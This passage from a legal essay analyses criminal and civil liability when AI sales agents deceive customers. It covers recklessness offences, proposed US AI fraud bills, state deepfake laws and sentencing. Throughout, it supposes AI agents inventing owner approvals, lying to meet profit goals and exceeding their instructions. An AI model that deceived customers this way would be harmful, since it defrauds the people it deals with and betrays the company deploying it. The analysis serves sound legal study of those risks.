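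His most promising idea comes from Australia, where courts can infer a company's state of mind from the systems it sets up. In *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), a college had removed two checks on its enrolment process, although it knew the checks protected people from recruiters who signed up unsuitable or unwitting students. The High Court held that the college had acted unconscionably under consumer law. A developer or software company that removed a check on false claims because it reduced sales would be in a similar position, even if no individual knew about a particular lie.

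Mukherjee and Chang propose a similar approach for AI, in which courts would examine the goal a system was built to pursue as evidence of human intent, its ability to predict outcomes as evidence of what people could foresee, and its safeguards as evidence of care. Rewarding a system for breaking the law would be evidence of specific intent, while telling it to maximise some measure "at all costs" might be evidence only of recklessness or negligence. They would assign most of the blame to the developer if the user gave an innocent instruction and weak safeguards failed, and to the user if he deliberately bypassed good ones.

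This would help most with the dealer, whose instructions and settings may be the only evidence of what he expected. It would help less with the unaware company. If the agent's logs contained a warning that it might mislead customers, Mukherjee and Chang would treat the developer as knowing about the risk. But a developer who should have read the warning and didn't was negligent, and wire fraud requires an intent to defraud. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen the lie, Mukherjee and Chang would find nobody at fault. Their five worked examples concern accidents, discrimination, policing and price-fixing, and none is a fraud prosecution.

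Registration would help identify who is behind an agent, but it would not settle whether they are liable. Blycha and colleagues propose a registry that would tie every agent to an identified legal person and make it possible to revoke the agent's authority. A customer could use it to find out who sent a lying agent, and purchasing agents could refuse to deal with unregistered ones. But the unaware company is already easy to find, and the man who ordered the scam would register under a stolen name or not at all.

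A recklessness offence would cover more cases. A legislature could punish anyone who uses an agent to deal with customers while consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it will get money by material lies. This would cover the dealer without proof that he was counting on the lies. It would also cover some companies that never learned of a particular lie. If a company's tests before launch showed the agent inventing an approval in three calls out of a hundred, and the company launched it anyway, its managers knew enough about the risk to be reckless.

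Such an offence would address a difficulty that also arises with human employees. It is much easier to show that a target encouraged cheating than that the person who set it intended the cheating. Employees of the bank Wells Fargo, under pressure from sales targets, opened millions of accounts that customers had not authorised. The bank paid $3 billion in 2020 to resolve criminal and civil investigations. Carrie Tolstedt, the executive who had run the division, pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination, not to fraud.

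A recklessness offence requires awareness of the risk, so a company that runs no tests is less exposed to prosecution than one that runs them and finds a problem. A negligence standard would remove that advantage, but it would make ordinary carelessness a crime. Blycha and colleagues offer a partial answer by arguing that published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have already made this kind of harm foreseeable, even if nobody can predict the particular lie. Their argument is a persuasive reason to make companies pay for the harm, but it is less persuasive as proof that a particular manager was aware of the risk.

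### Leaving the unaware company to civil law

Civil law already deals fairly well with false statements that nobody intended. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, connects the ruling to the old contract-law principle that courts ask how a reasonable listener would have understood the words, not what the speaker privately meant. A court can apply that principle without deciding what a chatbot means.

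American contract law generally lets a customer cancel a deal they made because of a material misstatement, even if the seller made it innocently. The FTC can also act against deceptive selling without proving intent, although a 2021 Supreme Court decision limited its power to recover customers' money.

Refunds would leave the company with most of its gain, because few customers will discover the lie. Suppose 100 customers renew at $50,000 each because of it, and five find out and get their money back. The company refunds $250,000 and keeps $4.75 million. To remove the gain, a court would have to make the company pay about 20 times the renewal price for each customer who found out. Ordinary damages are far lower, so a purely civil approach would need large statutory penalties or an agency with the power to inspect transcripts.

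### Punishment without fault

One objection to strict criminal liability is that it punishes people who did nothing wrong. A conviction carries blame as well as punishment, and a manager who tested the agent carefully and told it to be honest does not deserve blame for a lie he could not have predicted. Strict liability may also discourage lawful use of agents. Blycha and colleagues warn that companies will avoid agents if they cannot manage or insure the risk. The cryptocurrency group Coin Center argued similarly in the Peraire-Bueno case, telling the court that a conviction would "massively chill" participation in the systems concerned.

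Krook replies that the law already imposes strict liability on dangerous businesses such as chemical manufacturing, because it makes them vigilant, and that victims are treated unjustly if nobody is held responsible for a crime. American law has a comparable precedent in *United States v. Park* (1975). The Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a Baltimore warehouse, although he had delegated sanitation to others. But his fine was only $50 on each of five counts, and the Court allowed a defence for executives who were powerless to prevent the violation. The case supports a minor offence with a small penalty, but it is a poor basis for convicting someone of a fraud that carries up to 20 years in prison.

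The reply is stronger when the defendant is a company. A company cannot go to prison, and it is already guilty when a salesman lies without its knowledge. It is hard to see why automating his job should free the company from liability. The comparison is imperfect because the salesman is himself guilty of a crime and the AI agent is not. Federal prosecutors also consider a company's efforts to prevent crime when deciding whether to charge it, so a careful employer with one dishonest salesman often avoids prosecution.

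A legislature could write that leniency into the offence, as Parliament did in 2023 by giving companies a defence if they had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The dispute would then be over what is reasonable. A sales manager cannot listen to every call his staff make, but he can have a program search every transcript of an agent's conversations for claims that an owner has approved a payment. The law could therefore fairly hold a company that uses agents to a higher standard of supervision than one that employs people.

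## Proposed AI fraud offences and the arguments for and against naming the technology

The American bills on AI and fraud mostly target people who deliberately use AI to defraud others. They would do little about a company whose AI agent deceives people without anyone at the company knowing. Some of the bills also add less against deliberate fraud than press summaries suggest.

None of the federal bills discussed below is law. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed all of them as "introduced" on 3 August 2026, and they appear to be still pending in December. They are unlikely to pass this year. Schoeff (2026), in *Britt bill would launch national office to combat financial fraud*, reported in mid-November that the Senate might not act by the end of the year even on fraud bills that the House had passed overwhelmingly. Bills that have not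 passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### A penalty bill that lengthens no prison term

Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced the *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), H.R. 6306, in November 2025. Its stated purpose is "to increase penalties" for financial crimes that use AI. Lieu had introduced a 2024 version, which lapsed.

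The bill adds a sentence to the mail and wire fraud statutes that sets a maximum penalty of 20 years in prison, a fine of $1,000,000, or both for offences committed "with the assistance of artificial intelligence". The ordinary maximum prison term for both offences is already 20 years. The bill adds similar clauses to the laws on bank fraud, money laundering and impersonating a federal official, where the maximum prison terms for using AI also match the present ones (30, 20 and 3 years respectively).

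Press coverage gives a different impression. An NBC News report, which Lieu's office republished as *AI fraud bill seeks to criminalize deepfakes of federal officials* (2025), puts the new maximum for wire fraud at 30 years. Biometric Update's *Congress moves to confront the rise of deepfake fraud* describes "significantly steeper fines and prison sentences".

The bill raises the maximum fine, but only for smaller frauds. Under the general rule in FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 3571*, the maximum fine for wire fraud is now $250,000 or twice the gain or loss, whichever is higher. The man who cloned a voice to take $50,000 from a bookkeeper could be fined up to $250,000 now and up to $1,000,000 under the bill. If victims lose more than $500,000, twice the loss already exceeds $1,000,000, so the AI clause does not raise the limit. For a loss of $4.8 million, for example, the current limit is $9.6 million.

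A prosecutor seeking either of these larger fines would have to prove an extra fact to the jury, because the Supreme Court held in *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012) that juries must find any fact that raises the maximum fine. The size of the loss is usually easier to prove than the use of AI.

It is unclear how the bill would treat an AI fraud against a bank. Both fraud statutes already raise the maximum penalty to 30 years in prison and a $1,000,000 fine when the fraud affects a financial institution. The bill raises that fine to $2,000,000, whether or not the offender used AI, and puts the new AI clause, with its 20-year maximum, immediately after the bank provision. If a man cloned a customer's voice to trick a bank into releasing its own money, the AI clause, read literally, could lower his maximum from 30 years to 20. A court would probably apply the higher limit, but his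 lawyer could reasonably invoke the rule of lenity. The drafters could remove the doubt by adding a few words to preserve any higher penalty.

The phrase "with the assistance of" is also broad. The bill uses the definition of AI in a 2020 law, which includes machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people set. A phone keyboard that predicts the next word arguably meets this definition, so a fraudster who accepts its suggestions while typing a message asking for money would have had the assistance of AI.

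The text also does not require the defendant to have known this. In *Dean v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld a longer minimum sentence for a bank robber whose gun had gone off by accident, because the statute did not require that he meant to fire it. A court could read the AI clause the same way.

### An offence that depends on how good the fake is

Senators Tim Sheehy and Lisa Blunt Rochester introduced S. 3982, the *AI Fraud Accountability Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), in March 2026. The House companion is H.R. 7786, the *AI Fraud Accountability Act* (2026). The Senate bill would create a new offence of posing as a real or imaginary person in a "digital impersonation" with intent to defraud someone of "any money, paper, document, or thing of value". The maximum prison term would be three years.

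A digital impersonation is a visual or audio depiction that someone makes with software or other technological means, and that a reasonable person would find "indistinguishable" from an authentic one. The software need not be AI, despite the bill's title, but the offence does not cover a human mimic.

Suppose the man in Ohio uses a poor clone of the firm owner's voice. It sounds tinny and mispronounces the firm's name, but the bookkeeper is busy and pays. The man has committed wire fraud, since in most courts a victim's gullibility is no defence. But he has not committed digital impersonation, because a reasonable person would have noticed that the voice was fake. The bill has no provision on attempts, so he would escape this charge even if he had thought the clone was perfect.

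The parties could also dispute whether people can tell a good clone from a real voice. In the tests by Barrington, Cooper and Farid, listeners identified cloned voices slightly more often than chance. A defence expert could cite that result as evidence that people can tell the difference. The prosecutor could answer that the same listeners usually thought the clone and the real speaker were the same person. The jury would have to decide which result matters, perhaps without a recording of the call.

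The offence does not cover an agent that only sends text. An email in the owner's name is not a visual or audio depiction of him, however well the agent imitates his style. This excludes much of business email compromise, which cost American victims about $3 billion in 2025, according to the FBI. If the agent instead phones in a natural voice under an invented name, the bill covers it. In this respect the bill goes further than aggravated identity theft, which requires the offender to have used a real person's identity.

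The new offence would add some useful things to existing law:

- *Overseas reach.* The bill expressly applies to conduct abroad, a question on which appeals courts disagree for wire fraud. It still requires an interstate or foreign communication, and the Communications Act defines a foreign communication as one with an American end. A gang in Southeast Asia that phones Indiana is covered, but one that phones Singapore is not.
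- *Forfeiture.* Courts can already take the proceeds of wire fraud. The bill would also let them take computers and other personal property that the offender used.
- *Civil enforcement.* The FTC could seek penalties, and money for victims, more easily than it has been able to since a 2021 Supreme Court decision limited its powers. But it would have to prove intent to defraud, which it normally does not need to prove against deceptive sellers.
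- *What the swindler wants.* "Paper, document, or thing of value" is wider than "property". A deepfake that someone used to get a gaming licence might fall under the bill, although *Cleveland* put such licences beyond the mail fraud statute.

The bill also directs the FTC to list the ten foreign countries where the most violations originate and authorises it to seek agreements with them. Since so many offenders are abroad, these measures might do more good than the offence itself.

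Supporters make the larger claim that current law leaves a gap. The announcement from the office of Rep. Vern Buchanan, the House sponsor, says the bill "closes this gap". In the same announcement, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, says existing fraud laws were not designed for cheap voice cloning. Neither names a fraud that prosecutors had been unable to charge. Anyone who uses a convincing fake voice across state lines to cheat a person out of money already commits wire fraud, which carries a maximum sentence almost seven times as long as the bill's.

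The bill does not state that prosecutors may still charge wire fraud in such cases. They probably may, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Batchelder* (1979) that prosecutors can generally choose between overlapping offences. But some courts read the 1889 list of swindles as narrowing the mail fraud statute, and a Texas court recently dismissed wire fraud charges in a field with its own detailed law. Adding a sentence that preserves the older charges would help guard against similar rulings.

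### Making the caller admit to being software

The *Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), S. 3495, from Senators Amy Klobuchar and Shelley Moore Capito, relies mainly on civil enforcement. It bans replicating a person's image or voice with intent to defraud, "including through the use of artificial intelligence". The word "including" means the ban also covers a human mimic who intends to defraud. The bill also applies to people who give substantial help to an impersonator when they "should reasonably know" what the impersonator is doing. A voice-cloning company that ignored obvious signs of fraud could therefore be liable even if it lacked the knowledge required of a criminal accomplice.

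Its most distinctive rule requires a disclosure at the start of any call or text message that uses AI "to emulate a human being". This duty does not depend on an intent to deceive, so it would bind a company that does not know its AI sales agent makes false statements. Disclosure would not prevent those statements, and a bookkeeper might well believe a machine that tells her the owner has approved a bill. But regulators could check compliance by listening to the first few seconds of a call, which is much easier than working out what a company intended.

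The bill would also repair parts of the 1991 robocall law. It would extend one restriction on artificial voices to business phones by deleting the word "residential". Its definition of an artificial voice would probably cover a person speaking live through software that makes them sound like someone else. But the bill keeps the reference to number generators that made the law's definition of an autodialler obsolete, and part of the new disclosure duty depends on that definition.

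### Offences that states have already enacted

New Hampshire made the fraudulent use of deepfakes a felony from January 2025, a year after the fake Biden calls. The offender must knowingly create, distribute or present a deepfake of an identifiable person in order to harm that person's finances or reputation, or to do something similar such as harass or extort them. The offence fits a deepfake made to ruin a politician but fits fraud badly, because swindlers often clone the voice of someone other than the person they rob. A caller who clones a grandson's voice to take his grandmother's savings has no wish to harm the grandson, though ordinary theft law still covers the caller.

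Pennsylvania enacted an offence of digital forgery in July 2025. It requires an intent to defraud or injure someone, who need not be the person depicted. When the forgery is part of a scheme to defraud or steal, it is a third-degree felony, with a maximum sentence of seven years. But stealing $50,000 by deception was already a third-degree felony, so the new offence does not raise the maximum sentence in the bookkeeper's case.

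In 2024 Utah addressed AI through its existing offences instead of creating an AI fraud offence. A person can be guilty of any existing offence if he commits it with the aid of generative AI, or if he "intentionally prompts or otherwise causes" such a system to commit it. Lawyers could argue about whether "intentionally" applies to "otherwise causes", much as they argued about the grammar of the autodialler definition. This may not matter for fraud, because a prosecutor still has to prove the mental state required by the underlying offence. A companion rule for consumer protection law stops a business from defending itself by blaming its AI. That rule is probably more useful than any of the criminal provisions against a company that was unaware of what its AI was doing.

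### One sentence for a 4.8 million dollar fraud

Statutory maximums often have little effect on the sentence a judge imposes. Suppose a jury convicts a man with no criminal record on one count of wire fraud for using a cloned voice to take $4.8 million from a hospital system. A Missouri hospital system alleged a similar loss in the Manhattan case.

The federal Sentencing Guidelines start his offence at level 7 and add levels according to a table of losses. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) adjusted the table's thresholds for inflation from 1 November. When the change was still a proposal, Citizen Portal reported that the Commission would multiply the old figures by 1.36 and round them as it had in 2015. That method raises the threshold for adding 18 levels from $3.5 million to $4.76 million, which rounds to $5 million, so a loss of $4.8 million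 now adds only 16 levels.

A judge would probably add two more levels for "sophisticated means". Law360's *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda* reports that the Commission considered abolishing that increase but kept it.

The table compares possible charges before any reduction for a guilty plea or a clean record. The two-level increase for AI is hypothetical, and the last row assumes that judges would score the new offence as fraud.

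| Charge | Offence level | Guideline range | Statutory maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire fraud today | 7 + 16 + 2 = 25 | 57 to 71 months | 240 months |
| Wire fraud under H.R. 6306 | 25 | 57 to 71 months | 240 months |
| Wire fraud with a two-level increase for AI | 27 | 70 to 87 months | 240 months |
| Digital impersonation under S. 3982 | 6 + 16 + 2 = 24 | 51 to 63 months, cut to 36 | 36 months |

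H.R. 6306 leaves the sentencing range unchanged because it does not direct the Sentencing Commission to add an increase for AI. If Congress wants longer sentences, such a direction would do more than a new maximum, but a two-level increase would add little more than a year. It would also only restore the range the defendant would have faced in October, because the inflation adjustment has just lowered the offence level for the same fraud by two.

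Existing law can add more than that. If the man posed as a real executive, a conviction for aggravated identity theft would add a mandatory two years.

The 20-year maximum matters only for very large frauds. A loss of 129 million dollars, the total alleged in Manhattan, adds 24 levels. With two more for sophisticated means and two for ten or more victims, the range is 168 to 210 months. An AI increase would raise the range to 210 to 262 months, the top of which exceeds the 240-month maximum. Prosecutors can already seek a longer sentence than the maximum by charging several counts.

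Because S. 3982 sets a three-year maximum, a prosecutor in the hospital case who charged only the new AI offence would obtain a shorter sentence than one who charged an existing fraud offence.

### What it means for a law to be neutral

Legal scholars have argued about technology-neutral laws since the early years of the commercial internet. Bert-Jaap Koops, a Dutch law professor, pointed out in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006) that calling for technology neutrality can mean wanting the law to regulate effects and not tools, to treat conduct online and offline alike, to avoid favouring one technology over another, or to last. A statute can achieve some of these aims without achieving all of them. The wire fraud statute names a tool, but it has lasted for more than 70 years and treats fraud with a cloned voice the same as fraud by a skilled human mimic.

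In *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (2007), Chris Reed distinguished laws that are indifferent to technology from those that address one technology without favouring any way of building it. The distinction helps explain why the robocall law's term "artificial voice" has aged better than its definition of an autodialler, which depends on one component. The impersonation bill avoids this problem because it covers "any other computer-generated or technological means".

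Neutral laws are durable, but it is easy to exaggerate how durable. The old English deception offences named no machine and still failed. In *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016), a study of copyright, Brad Greenberg argued that neutral wording mostly leaves judges to fit the law to unforeseen inventions. In fraud cases, judges have found it easy to apply the law to new media but much harder to interpret "scheme to defraud".

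A stronger argument against an AI penalty is that it would treat similar frauds unequally. Suppose one man takes $50,000 from a bookkeeper by using software to imitate her employer's voice, and another takes the same amount by doing the imitation himself. It is hard to see why the second man deserves less punishment. A supporter of the penalty could reply that the law punishes armed robbery more severely than unarmed robbery. But a gun creates a danger that the theft alone does not, so the supporter would have to identify a similar danger in the software.

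The practical argument against naming AI is that prosecutors would have to prove it was used, which they don't have to do when they charge wire fraud. Biometric Update reports that civil liberties groups have asked how prosecutors will prove AI involvement and how courts will treat media that mix real and artificial material. Proof will sometimes be easy, as when investigators find the cloning program on a laptop or get records from the company that supplied it. But if the call was live and nobody recorded it, the only witness may be someone who was sure she was talking to her boss. As fakes improve, AI use would also become harder to prove from the sound alone, so the offence would be hardest to prove when the fraudster used the best technology.

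### The case for naming AI

Four arguments favour a law that names AI, and they don't all support the same kind of law.

One argument for naming AI is fair notice, the principle that a person should be able to learn from the statute that his conduct is a crime. Someone who clones a voice to steal doesn't need this notice, because he already knows that stealing is a crime. Managers who use AI sales agents need to know how much checking the law expects of them, but the penalty and impersonation bills do not specify this. Klobuchar's bill does give managers notice of a duty to disclose, which they might not have guessed they had.

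Another argument for naming the technology is that legislators should decide how far the law reaches. In *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), the law professor Paul Ohm argued that a neutral law lets the government extend its power to technologies that legislators never considered. When a technology-specific law becomes outdated, legislators have to revisit the subject. Ohm was writing about police surveillance, but criminal statutes also give the government power over people, and prosecutors spent decades extending mail fraud into areas that Congress had never debated.

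The argument depends on Congress returning to the subject. Congress has not changed the autodialler definition since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision, and that delay harms the people who get the calls. Ohm's point is most persuasive where a new law would make something criminal for the first time, so it has little force for wire fraud, which has been a crime since 1952.

Ohm told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that centuries-old common-law principles are flexible enough to handle civil cases involving AI, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports. He also said that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders, could limit hacking and other criminal laws in some cases. He encouraged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. Consistent with his earlier work, he trusts judges to adapt rules about compensation but wants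 legislators to decide when the government gets new powers.

Supporters of heavier penalties argue that AI adds harm beyond the money lost. A swindler who clones a voice wrongs the person he imitates as well as the one he robs, and he can reach far more people. Frequent fakes could also make people distrust genuine calls from their families. The sentencing guidelines already increase sentences for larger losses, more victims and mass-marketing, and the offence of aggravated identity theft partly covers the wrong to the person imitated. The guidelines have no equivalent for the wider loss of trust, but nobody has measured that loss. A flat increase for AI "assistance" would also apply to a fraudster who used AI only to correct his spelling, which does not add to the distrust.

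The last argument appeals to people who think the fraud statutes are too broad. An offence that covers only convincing fake voices and images would catch fewer people than one that covers "any scheme or artifice to defraud", and three years is a lighter penalty than 20. But a narrow offence protects defendants only if it replaces the broad one. The impersonation bill leaves the wire fraud statute in place, so it would give prosecutors another charge to bring or bargain with, much as the spam law did. People who worry about overbroad fraud laws should oppose the bill in its present form.

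### Burger's stopgap

Chief Justice Warren Burger suggested a compromise in his dissent in *United States v. Maze* (1974), the case of the travelling card thief. He wrote that when a new fraud appears, the mail fraud statute serves as a "stopgap device" until Congress can pass a law that deals with it directly. He noted that prosecutors had used the statute against crooked sellers of securities before the Securities Act of 1933, and against loan sharks and sellers of worthless land before Congress passed laws on extortionate lending and land sales in 1968.

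On this view, lawmakers don't have to choose between a broad law and a specific one. The wire fraud statute would cover fraud using cloned voices now, and Congress would add an AI law once it understood the problem.

His examples set a standard for such a law, though, because each did something that the mail fraud statute could not. The Securities Act made companies register their shares and disclose facts to investors before selling. The lending law covered threats of violence, which need not involve a lie. The land sales law required sellers to give buyers a report on the property. A duty to disclose that a caller is software would meet this standard. The penalty bill would not, because it attaches the words "artificial intelligence" to conduct that is already criminal and to prison terms that already apply.

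Congress's response to *Maze* shows that a specific law can follow the stopgap without being tied to one technology. In 1984, partly because of the decision, Congress filled the gap with a bank fraud statute that protects a type of victim and does not require any particular tool. It passed a separate law on cards that year, but defined "access device" broadly enough to include account numbers and codes.

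The stopgap also tends to be permanent. Prosecutors still add mail and wire fraud charges in securities cases, more than 90 years after the law that was meant to replace them. Burger's account explains well why Congress has passed specific laws, but it gives little reason to expect that an AI offence would reduce reliance on the general fraud offences.

### The laws applied to five agents

In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses offers an alternative to simply choosing between neutral and specific laws. She distinguishes four problems that a new technology can cause: legislators may want to restrict something that was not possible before, it may be uncertain how an old rule applies, the rule may now cover too much or too little, or it may no longer serve a purpose. Legislators should first work out which of these has happened, because they need different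 remedies.

The five cases of the lying sales agent show why this helps. The table below assumes that the agent calls by phone, using a convincing human voice and an invented human name, except where two agents deal with each other. Wire fraud and H.R. 6306 share a column because the bill changes only the penalty. The last column covers an offence of consciously disregarding a substantial risk that one's sales agent will get money by material lies.

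| Case | Wire fraud, with or without H.R. 6306 | Digital impersonation (S. 3982) | Recklessness offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ordered scam | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| The profit goal | Guilty if the dealer was counting on lies | The same | Guilty |
| The ignored complaint | Probably guilty once the manager had read the transcripts | The same | Guilty from the same day |
| The unaware company | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty only if someone knew of the risk, for example from tests |
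| The two agents | Probably guilty if a person ordered the lie | Not guilty if the agents exchange only text | Depends on what staff knew, and on whether a lie to software counts |

The law needs no change to deal with the ordered scam. The case of the two agents is uncertain, because American courts have not settled whether someone can defraud a person by lying to his software. Britain's Fraud Act has a clause on false statements to machines that does not mention AI, and Congress could settle the question with a similar one. Neither the penalty bill nor the impersonation bill has such a clause.

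Reasonable people can disagree about whether the law covers too little in the case of the unaware company. Both bills would name AI but still require intent to defraud, so neither would change the outcome of that case. The civil duty to disclose would apply to all four phone cases, including this one, but breaking it is a different wrong from taking $50,000 by a lie.

The closest federal proposal on mental state comes from Senator Josh Hawley. According to Roll Call, he announced in September 2026 that he would introduce a bill making AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also confirm that prosecutors can bring hacking charges against AI companies and against people who use an agent to commit a crime. Hawley was concerned about agents that break into computer systems, so the criminal part of the bill might not cover an agent that talks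 a bookkeeper into paying. But the distinction between design and deployment could also apply to fraud. It would separate a developer who sells an agent that he knows invents approvals from a dealer who buys a sound agent and tells it to get renewals "by whatever works".

The argument for naming AI is also strongest for a recklessness offence. A legislature could write one without mentioning technology, by punishing anyone who knowingly runs a serious risk that their human or automated sales agents will deceive customers for them. The same rule would then apply to a bank that sets impossible sales targets and a company that uses an untested AI agent. But it would also expose many ordinary sales managers to prosecution, a much larger change than anyone now proposes for AI. Limiting the offence to automated agents would let the legislature try the lower standard of recklessness on a smaller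 group, who can test their agents before using them and search every transcript afterwards.

Companies will try to use that limit to avoid the offence. A company could have an AI system write the lies and hire people to read them aloud. The drafters could close this gap by covering statements that software composes, whoever delivers them, but then the offence would also reach a salesman who reads out an email that a chatbot drafted for him.
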